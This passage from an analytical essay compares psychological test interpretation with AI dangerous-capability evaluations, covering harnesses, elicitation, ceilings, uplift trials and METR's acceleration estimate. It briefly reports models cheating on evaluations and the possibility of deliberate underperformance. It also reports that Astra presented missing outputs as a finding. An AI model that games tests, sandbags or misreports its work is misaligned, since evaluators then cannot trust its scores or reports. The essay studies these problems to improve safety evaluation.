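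The table also shows that a fixed statistical rule implies a particular ratio of harm to cost. Applying safeguards whenever the 95% band reaches the threshold means applying them whenever the probability that the model is over the threshold is above 2.5%. That is the right rule only if the harm the safeguards would prevent, if the model is over the threshold, is 40 times their cost. The 2.5% cut-off may be far too high for a cheap safeguard against mass casualties and too low for an expensive safeguard against a modest harm.

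Taken too far, the calculation would require safeguards on every model. No test reduces the probability to zero, so a developer who treats the possible harm as unlimited will always find safeguards justified. This can also happen when the harm is finite. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 3% chance that its tests have missed the model's real ability altogether, whatever the score. The probability then never falls below 3%, so with a trigger of 2%, even a model that scored 60 would need safeguards.

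Sometimes that is the correct result. If the safeguards impose little burden and the harm is grave, a developer may be right to put them on all its models, but then it doesn't need the test to make that decision. The test can change the decision only if a low enough score would bring the probability below the trigger, and the developer should be able to say in advance what that score is.

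## When a low score cannot be trusted

The 6% chance that Model M's true error-recovery score is 100 or higher accounts only for ordinary measurement error. The estimate holds only if the test gave the model a fair chance to notice and correct its mistakes. If the testing software had deleted the model's notes after every step, the score of 91 would reflect the software as much as the model's ability to recover from errors.

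Suppose that, after seeing the results, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that something like this happened. If it did, the score would be uninformative, and the developer would have to guess the chance that the model is above the threshold, say 50%. The overall probability would then be 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 15%. That is more than twice the original 6% and enough to justify the safeguards against the smaller harm, which were worth applying above 10%.

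A high score is better evidence of ability than a low score is of inability. Someone who repeats nine digits backwards has the memory to do it, but someone who manages only two may have a poor memory or may be exhausted, uninterested or unable to hear the examiner. Most things that can spoil a whole test lower the score. Ordinary measurement error, however, raises scores as often as it lowers them, so Justice Alito's preference for higher IQ scores went too far.

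A high score can be invalid too. A person may have seen the questions before, and a model may have been trained on them or found a way to cheat. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating during an evaluation. Once an evaluator has ruled out such explanations, a high score shows that the ability exists, but trusting a low score requires more checks.

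### How psychologists check for invalid scores

Performance validity tests help psychologists judge whether a person's scores reflect what the person can do. Some are separate tests that look harder than they are. For example, the psychologist might show someone 50 pictures, then show 50 pairs and ask which picture in each pair is familiar. Most people with genuine memory problems still do well, so a poor result suggests another cause. Someone who guessed every time would get about 25 right and would have only about a 3 in 1,000 chance of scoring 15 or lower. A person who scores that low probably recognized many of the pictures and chose the unfamiliar ones instead.

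Other validity tests, called embedded indicators, check for implausible results on an ordinary subtest. They take no extra time, but people with real impairments may also fail that subtest.

Psychologists who don't check whether a test result is valid may mistake lack of engagement for brain disease. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population*, a meta-analysis, warns that this can lead to a wrong diagnosis and useless or even harmful treatment. Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues (2021), in *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment*, support checking the validity of each test result for everyone a neuropsychologist examines, in ordinary clinics as well as in legal cases.

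When a person fails a validity test, their low scores are poor evidence of impairment. The failure doesn't show that the person is healthy, since someone with a real brain injury may also make little effort, and it doesn't show a motive. Any good scores from the same session remain useful as a minimum, because the person can do at least that well.

A failed validity check may itself be a false alarm. In *Multivariate Models of Performance Validity*, Erdodi (2022) tested an index that combines several embedded indicators and counts both how many a person failed and how badly. He compared it with established separate validity tests in 452 adults referred for assessment. The index caught 65% of the invalid performances (sensitivity 0.65) and correctly passed 97% of the valid ones (specificity 0.97).

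How much a psychologist can trust a failure on this index depends on how common invalid performance is. *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation* estimated a rate of about 10% to 30% among adults being assessed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. With Erdodi's figures, a failure would correctly indicate invalid performance 71% of the time if the rate were 10%, and 90% of the time if it were 30%. Erdodi also found an indeterminate range between pass and fail, which he regards as a legitimate third result.

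Giving more validity tests catches more invalid performances but also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly fails 10% of people who are doing their best, and the tests' mistakes are unrelated, about 41% of those people will fail at least one of five tests.

| Validity tests given | Honest test-takers who fail at least one | Honest test-takers who fail at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | – |
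| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% |

Requiring two failures works well with five tests but badly with 20. If the tests' mistakes are correlated, fewer people will fail any test, but those who do may fail several. *Cognitive Underperformance* recommends giving multiple validity tests but does not settle how many failures should count in a large battery.

A validity test that works for one group may also fail for another. *Examining the Clinical Utility of Selected Memory-Based Embedded Performance Validity Tests* tested four embedded indicators on patients with multiple sclerosis. It measured how likely each indicator was to rank a random valid performance above a random invalid one, where guessing would give 0.5. None of the four exceeded 0.70, the usual minimum, and combining them did not seem to help.

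### When the setup changes the score

For AI systems, the most common reason for a misleadingly low score is probably poor elicitation, meaning that the evaluator's prompts, tools, time limits or training failed to bring out what the model can do. Better elicitation can raise a score more than switching to a new model does.

The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game and carries out its moves.

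ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. The adapted run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run. By November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) gives its score in the standard harness as 70.3%. The newer model therefore scored 7.6 points higher than the older one in the standard harness, while changing the harness raised the older model's score by 37.2 points.

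GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none," far higher than its score in the standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how a harness can have such a large effect. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the explanation.

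ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapted harness to see how a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Psychologists do something similar when they give a timed subtest by the rules and then let the person continue past the time limit. They can't use the norm tables to score the extra result, but it may show that the person was slow rather than unable.

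A danger threshold usually concerns what a model can do with the features available to its users, so the adapted score is the relevant one. A harness like the standard one is especially likely to lower Model M's error-recovery score, because a model without a record of why it took a step will have trouble detecting that the step was a mistake.

### More time, more tries and more training

The same problem affects tests of dangerous capabilities. AISI's *More compute, more capability* examines the effect of letting models process more text on its narrow cybersecurity tasks. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (short pieces of words) per task increased the leading models' time horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

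A low token limit first hides a model's ability to do the longest tasks, because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens. On one of AISI's simulated networks, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete, no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million.

Newer models also gain more from a higher token limit. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that kept using an old limit could therefore underestimate both how capable its newest model is and how fast its models are improving.

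If the score is still rising when the evaluator stops, it is only a lower bound. A flat curve is more reassuring. AISI found one on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, such as by running a program. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a curve can also flatten because the test keeps the model from using the extra tokens well. For example, a harness that deletes the model's reasoning might flatten the curve of a model that could have kept improving.

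Elicitation doesn't always raise scores much. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that additional training meant to make OpenAI's gpt-oss better at hacking exercises produced only minimal gains. Letting the model make several attempts and choose the best also helped only slightly. By the paper's estimate, the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them at least once. The model never refused an exercise, so refusals don't explain the low scores.

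That is much better evidence of a real limitation than a single low score. It is still not conclusive, because the researchers also saw the model mismanage its time, struggle with its tools and abandon promising approaches too early. Its training did not fix these problems, but a better harness might compensate for some of them.

Models may also underperform deliberately.

### One success or every success

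An average score doesn't show whether a model always fails on the same tasks or fails some of the time on each task, and repeated tries help only in the second case. Real models do some of both. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated tries could therefore raise the share of tasks it solves from roughly half to about two-thirds, but perhaps no further.

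In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency directly, using 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 sets of four similar questions. They ran each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get a whole set right in 16 tries, four on each question.

| Measure | Best five models | Harm for which it matters most |
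|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 16 tries | 100% | An attack that someone can retry cheaply and unnoticed |
| Success on a single try | 96% to 98% | An attack with only one chance |
| Success on all 16 tries | 86% on average | A long operation that a single mistake would ruin or expose |

Accidental harm comes from the model's failures. A model that succeeds 97% of the time fails about 30 times in 1,000 uses, which may be too many for a hospital or a power company. The same inconsistency that hinders an attacker's long operation can injure people who rely on the model for ordinary work.

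If each of 16 tries had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only about 61% of the time. The actual figure was 86% because the models' failures clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

When a model always gets a question wrong, repeating the question doesn't help, but rewording it might. Among the best 12 models, failing one question only weakly predicted failure on the other three in its set, so most such failures don't show that the model lacks the underlying skill. An evaluator who tests a dangerous skill with only one version of each question could easily mistake a failure caused by awkward wording for a lack of ability.

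The benchmark probably exaggerates how inconsistent models are in everyday use, since Kelly and colleagues chose only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. It also can't show that models are less consistent than people. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them repeatedly or on the reworded versions.

### Tests that run out of difficulty

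A score can also be too low because the test has no harder questions. Psychologists call this a ceiling. If Model M had answered every knowledge question correctly and the highest possible score were 130, its true knowledge score could be well above 130, which would make the gap with error recovery wider than 39 points.

This ceiling wouldn't affect a decision at a threshold of 100, since the model is above 100 either way, but it would make the test useless at a threshold of 140, because every model would score below that however capable it was.

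METR's time horizons are close to the longest its tasks can reliably measure. METR fits a curve to a model's success rates on software tasks of different lengths, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts 50% success. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

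Even success on all five of the longest tasks would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to 100% on tasks like these.

The interval for Mythos Preview extends much further above the estimate than below it. METR (2026) gave a similarly lopsided interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes with a range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Failures on longer tasks would make the upper end more precise, but a test with few long tasks provides few chances to observe them.

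AISI has the same difficulty. As of May 2026, the longest task in its narrow cybersecurity suite took a person 12 hours, and AISI could not tell how sharply the newest models' reliability would fall on longer tasks. If the suite hasn't changed, the later estimate of 14 hours is longer than any task in it.

A ceiling can also conceal progress from one model to the next. ARC Prize lists scores of 99.95% for GPT-6 and 100% for GPT-6.2 in its adapted harness, a difference too small to mean much, but their scores in the standard harness differ by 7.6 points. The adapted harness better shows what a model can do, but these puzzles are no longer hard enough to show whether a new model can do more. If a developer used such a test to argue that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one, the similar scores might only reflect the lack of harder questions.

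### What must be true before a low score counts

Before treating Model M's 91 as evidence of safety, the developer must show that the model attempted the tasks and that the equipment worked. Refusals can lower a score even on harmless questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time on Humanity's First Exam, which lowered the share of questions it answered correctly on all 16 tries from 67.4% to 63.0%. Models are likely to refuse far more often when asked about dangerous subjects, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions.

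Like a psychologist, the developer can use an easy test that almost everyone passes. If Model M can't open a file or read an error message in the test environment, its failure on harder tasks is weak evidence about its error recovery. These checks should be easy for comparable models rather than for people, because Kelly and colleagues found that the kinds of questions people found easiest, such as counting objects in a picture, were often among the hardest for models. The developer should also run a system or person known to be good at error recovery through the same setup. If that system or person also scores poorly, the test can't detect the skill.

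Next, the developer must show that a realistic attacker could not easily do better. The Forum suggests matching the elicitation to the resources such an attacker would have. It distinguishes faults that are easy to fix, such as poor prompts, from limits that only some attackers could overcome and from fundamental limits. Only fundamental limits support a general claim of safety. For error recovery, the developer would need to keep the model's reasoning between steps, try additional training, and raise the token limit until the score stops improving.

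The Forum points out that an attacker could also use two models, each strong where the other is weak. So a low error-recovery score is reassuring only if no other available model could find Model M's mistakes.

The test must include tasks about as difficult as the harm requires, so that a model with the ability could pass. The developer must also count successes in a way that fits the harm.

The result also needs a safety margin and an expiry date. Users often discover better prompts and tools within months of a model's release, so the Forum suggests specifying in advance when to test again. A model that scored 91 last spring may be unchanged, but people may now know how to use it much better.

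Suppose that, after these checks, the developer puts the chance that the test concealed the model's real ability at 5% instead of 20%. The probability that Model M is above the threshold then falls from about 15% to 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 8%. That is below the 10% at which the safeguards against the smaller harm become worthwhile, so the developer could leave them out. Without the checks, the developer would need those safeguards at the same score of 91.

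## From test scores to real-world effects

Even after every check, Model M's 91 is still a test result, while a danger threshold describes what happens when people use the model. Psychologists face the same gap when they diagnose intellectual disability, and they don't rely on an IQ score alone.

### Why a diagnosis needs more than an IQ score

The diagnosis has nearly the same three criteria as Alabama's legal test: significant limitations in intellectual functioning, usually shown by a score about two standard deviations below average; significant limitations in adaptive functioning, or how a person manages daily life; and onset in childhood or adolescence. Tassé and Kim (2023), in *Examining the Relationship between Adaptive Behavior and Intelligence*, call intelligence and adaptive behavior "essential components" of the diagnosis.

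Adaptive functioning covers conceptual skills such as handling money, social skills such as keeping friends, and practical skills such as cooking or taking a bus. A psychologist usually measures it by asking a parent, teacher or carer a standard set of questions. The answers produce a score on the same scale as IQ, but with its own norm group.

The questions cover what the person usually does without help, whereas an intelligence test measures the person's best work, in a quiet room, on problems that someone else has set out. A person who can correctly explain how a budget works may still run out of money every month.

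*Assessment of adaptive behavior in people with intellectual disabilities* argues that intelligence tests are a poor guide to how well someone with an intellectual disability copes from day to day, and that adaptive behavior is the best measure of how severe the disability is. The DSM-5 also grades severity by adaptive functioning rather than IQ.

IQ scores and measures of adaptive functioning agree only partly. Tassé and Kim found a modest to moderate correlation in 57 young people aged 4 to 21, and they note that the link may be stronger at lower levels of ability. In *Intelligence profiles and adaptive behaviors of high-functioning autism spectrum disorder*, full-scale IQ correlated at 0.38 with overall adaptive functioning in autistic children. The correlation was higher, at 0.57, for everyday academic skills, which most resemble what the test measures. Among children with speech and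 language disorders, IQ had no significant correlation with social or practical skills.

*Associations between executive functions, intelligence and adaptive behaviour in children and adolescents* reports a lower correlation of 0.21 in a group with mild intellectual disability. The result was not statistically significant, and its p-value implies a sample of about 34. That gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.51, so the result doesn't contradict the other studies. The children's IQs also probably fell within a narrow range, which tends to lower a correlation.

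If the correlation between IQ and adaptive scores were 0.40 in the whole population, people with an IQ of 70 would average 88 on the adaptive scale, and only about 10% of them would score 70 or below. With a correlation of 0.60, about 16% would. A psychologist who inferred daily functioning from IQ alone would often be wrong.

### Does functional evidence let judgment override measurement?

A carer's account of someone's daily life seems less reliable than a test score. The carer may forget, exaggerate or dislike the person, and an assessor who already has an opinion can find anecdotes to support it. Justice Alito's complaint in *Hamm v. Smith* about using shopping habits to settle an IQ question partly reflected this concern.

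In *Moore v. Texas*, the Texas court treated the prisoner's mowing lawns and playing pool for money as evidence that he was not intellectually disabled. The Supreme Court faulted it for dwelling on such strengths, because people with intellectual disabilities usually have some.

But the remedy is to measure daily functioning properly. Adaptive scales have norms and known measurement error, and a psychologist can question several people who know the person in different settings. The diagnosis also requires both a low IQ and poor daily functioning, so someone with an IQ of 100 can't receive it because of poor daily functioning alone. The adaptive evidence bears on a separate question and doesn't change the IQ score. This reply seems right for standardized evidence that others can check, but much weaker for an assessor's impressions.

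AI has two rough counterparts to adaptive functioning. One is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. The other is observed performance, which is how well a system does real work by the standards that apply to people. OpenAI defines its High threshold in biology in terms of uplift, so a trial with novices can test for it more directly than any knowledge test can.

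### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had no more than about ten participants. This trial recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

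The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. They then worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represent a process with both beneficial and dangerous uses. They had to work out which methods and materials to use, and could try each task as often as they liked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

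The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people managed it with AI and five without.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (about 0.97 to 1.60) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (about 1.02 to 1.60) |
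| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. The apparently clear benefit in the third row comes from an analysis that leaves out 25 people who missed too many sessions, and it is one of several comparisons. For the last row, the researchers fitted a model after seeing the data, pooling all five tasks because there were so few successes. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a task of this type.

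Participants with AI also got further before failing. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The same people took part in every step, so the 21 results aren't independent. But partial progress was the better early warning on AISI's cyber ranges, and it may be for these tasks too.

The trial was much less sensitive than planned because fewer participants succeeded than expected. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core sequence, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require roughly 320 people in each group.

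### Did the tests predict the effect?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues note that leading models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, troubleshooting and laboratory procedure design. They chose the models for the trial partly because of such scores. Anyone who had used those scores to predict what novices would achieve would have expected a completion rate far above 5.2%.

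The contrast is sharper with *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which compared novices with and without AI on computer-based written and coding tests. AI raised their adjusted accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the benchmarks used to help choose models for the laboratory trial, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without.

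The study describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but its interval of 2.63 to 6.87 is for an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. The corresponding odds ratio for the core laboratory sequence is 0.78, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.0. The intervals overlap slightly, so a similar effect in both settings is possible but unlikely. The computer-based tests probably overpredicted how much AI would help novices in the laboratory.

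One likely reason is that novices can't tell when a model is wrong. Experts write most benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner has to know what to ask and then judge the reply. In the trial, models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and materials for one task. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. They also lost confidence in AI's help over the weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

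The earlier chain calculation, in which a person and Model M each handled the stages they were better at, assumed that the person knew when to rely on the model, but these novices often didn't. Model M would be poorly suited to helping them, since noticing mistakes is its weakest skill as well as theirs.

The experts made the opposite mistake on the cell-growing task. They expected it to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. A bottleneck assessment based on that expectation would have treated the skill as a barrier when it mostly isn't one.

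This is only limited direct evidence about the models of December 2026. The models available on the trial's first day are now at least 17 months old, and the newest in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, joined in August 2025. GPT-5, which participants received about three-quarters of the way through, scores 150 on Epoch's capability index, compared with 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately, so the full process would be harder than the trial.

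### Epoch's own work as a test

Epoch AI has measured how well models do work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Reviewers grade the output against the requirements they would expect a human employee to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the first round, at 65% each. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it, and the models may have met mostly the easier items, so the scores don't mean that the models were 65% of the way to replacing anyone.

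One of Astra's failures resembles Model M's. While running a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a major finding about those models. A test of Astra's ability to write experiment code would not have caught this.

Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports the November results for six models. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's capability index. Astra placed higher on the index than its predecessor but showed no visible gain on these tasks, as the predecessor had also averaged 65% in October.

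A 17-point gap in items met could mean a proportionally larger gap in usable work. If a task had ten items and success on each were independent, a model with an 82% chance of meeting each item would meet all ten about 14% of the time, and one with a 65% chance would do so about 1% of the time. Real items aren't independent, because one bad decision can spoil several of them.

The results show that two models with the same overall score can differ in practical value, which the index's developers never denied. This difference doesn't establish which model is more dangerous. The tasks come from one research organization and call for taste and judgment, and graders at another company might weigh the items differently. In the October round, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. A harm that requires only well-defined steps could therefore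 be closer than an average of 65% suggests.

The standard has already been met for one task, basic chart-making. Hong, Burnham and Bye removed that task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

### How much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the pace of AI progress, so the evidence has to come from inside a company. METR examined this evidence from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

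METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's team was not unanimous.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
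| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the second row better represents what can be concluded from the index.

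METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. But it had no comparison group like the one in an uplift trial, so it had to work out from records and interviews what would have happened at Anthropic without AI.

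*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, when AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but it believes that AI explained most of the faster pace by October 2026. Public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because much of what persuaded METR is secret.

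### Twelve times faster, or twice?

In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work by about 12 times on average. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, because of the survey's small sample and the way the questions were framed. Adaptive behavior scales also depend on what people report, but their designers have checked the questions and collected norms.

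The two figures could still both be right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains how. Suppose that half of earlier progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double:

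0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Developing algorithms also takes labor and computing power, since researchers have to test their ideas. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of the speedup in labor, so tripling the rate requires researchers to work nine (3²) times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

Her result depends heavily on those assumptions, so its closeness to 12 only weakly supports either figure. But the calculation shows how a very large gain in one part of a process can produce a modest gain in the whole. Something similar may have happened with the novices, who gave better answers but were still limited by their laboratory skills.

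### A threshold of two and an estimate of about two

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is about two years of progress in one year. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that this threshold has already been crossed. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic had said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that report.

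The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the choice of baseline could easily matter more than that difference. Cotra reads the policy as comparing current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress was unusually slow before October 2025, the later speedup would look larger than it was. This is the norm-group problem again, except that the comparison is with a period of time instead of a group of people.

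In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold." The two judgments are consistent, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of METR's key evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, this included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that such details could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, given what the threshold is meant to prevent, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment.

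The old objection to functional evidence is strong here because outsiders cannot check how METR got from the records to "about twice." METR's judgment is still worth more than Anthropic's own, since METR accepted no payment from the company and kept control of its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress should ask for the full version. A regulator with access to it could check the reasoning without publishing anything useful to competitors.

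### When a trial should outweigh a profile

Suppose that Model M's threshold concerns help to novices, and that its developer, looking at the five scores, thinks there is a 50% chance that the model at least triples a novice's odds of success. The developer runs a trial as sensitive as the one by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, with a 73% chance of detecting a tripling and a 5% chance of a false alarm. It finds no significant effect. The probability of a tripling is now:

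(0.5 × 0.27) / (0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 22%

The trial would detect a doubling only 36% of the time, so finding no significant benefit lowers the probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. A significant benefit would have raised the probability to 88% for a doubling and 94% for the larger effect. Uplift in a small trial is therefore strong evidence, even if the model's capability profile has an obvious weak spot, but much of the concern remains if the trial finds none. With a 22% probability of the larger effect remaining, the developer would still apply the safeguards that were worth having above 10%.

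A null result should outweigh high test scores when the trial was large enough to detect the smallest effect that matters and its participants resembled the people the threshold describes. Users' skill is particularly easy to misjudge. Forty percent of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and a determined attacker with months to practice might use the same models much better. A trial with undergraduates is of little use for a threshold about expert teams, and the capability profile may be the better guide there.

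A test profile is also faster to produce than a trial. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended, by which time developers had released newer models. A developer can repeat a battery of tests on every version in a few days. It makes sense to run an occasional trial to learn what a given set of scores means in practice, and then to monitor the scores for signs that the trial's results are out of date.

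Model M's developer could write such a rule before the trial begins. If the trial used the version that scored 91 on error recovery and a later version scores 112, the 21-point rise exceeds the 16-point critical gap. The later version has then almost certainly improved at the skill novices most lack, so the developer should stop citing the old null result and repeat the trial.

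## Where the comparison with human test-takers fails

Many of the figures behind Model M's results come from human experts, including the average of 100, the correlation of 0.60 between tests, and the base rates that make a 39-point gap look rare. A psychologist relies on five assumptions when applying figures like these to a new patient, and all five are harder to justify for an AI system. The assumptions are that someone has sampled the population the patient belongs to, the test measures the same thing in the patient as in that sample, abilities correlate in a known way, the patient is one fairly stable person, and the patient has not seen the questions before.

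### No population to sample

Test publishers can use a census to recruit adults who resemble a country's population. AI models have no census, and it isn't clear which of them should count. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few pretrained ones (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*). Researchers also disagree about whether a model resembles one person or a whole population, since different prompts can make it answer like different people.

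Thousands of related models contain less information than their number suggests. Suppose 4,500 models belong to 20 families of 225, and scores within a family correlate at 0.9. Their average score is then only about as precise as the average of 22 unrelated models:

4,500 / (1 + 224 × 0.9) = 22

AI norms would also go out of date quickly. Publishers usually renew the Wechsler norms after a decade or more, but developers design each AI model to improve on earlier ones, a pattern *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls an "engineered trajectory." Norms based on models from GPT-5.1's time, for example, would have been outdated within months. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, GPT-5.1 scored 17.6% and the Pro version of its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 54.2%, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*.

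Without a population, a developer can't make the standard correction for regression to the mean, which shrinks an obtained score toward the population mean:

estimated true score = mean + reliability × (obtained score − mean)

If the developer shrinks Model M's 91 toward the experts' mean of 100, the estimate is 100 + 0.85 × (91 − 100), or 92.4. But Model M averages 115 across the five tests, so 100 may be too low an expected score for it. Shrinking toward 115 instead gives 94.6.

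For a human expert, the norm group would be enough to answer the question, because the correlations between tests show how much weight to give each of the other four scores. The best estimate for an expert with Model M's scores is 99. A developer might instead compare Model M with other AI systems. If leading models averaged 85 on error recovery and their true scores had a standard deviation of 5, the estimate would be 88.

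| Treatment of Model M's 91 | Estimated true score | Chance that the true score is 100 or higher |
|---|---|---|
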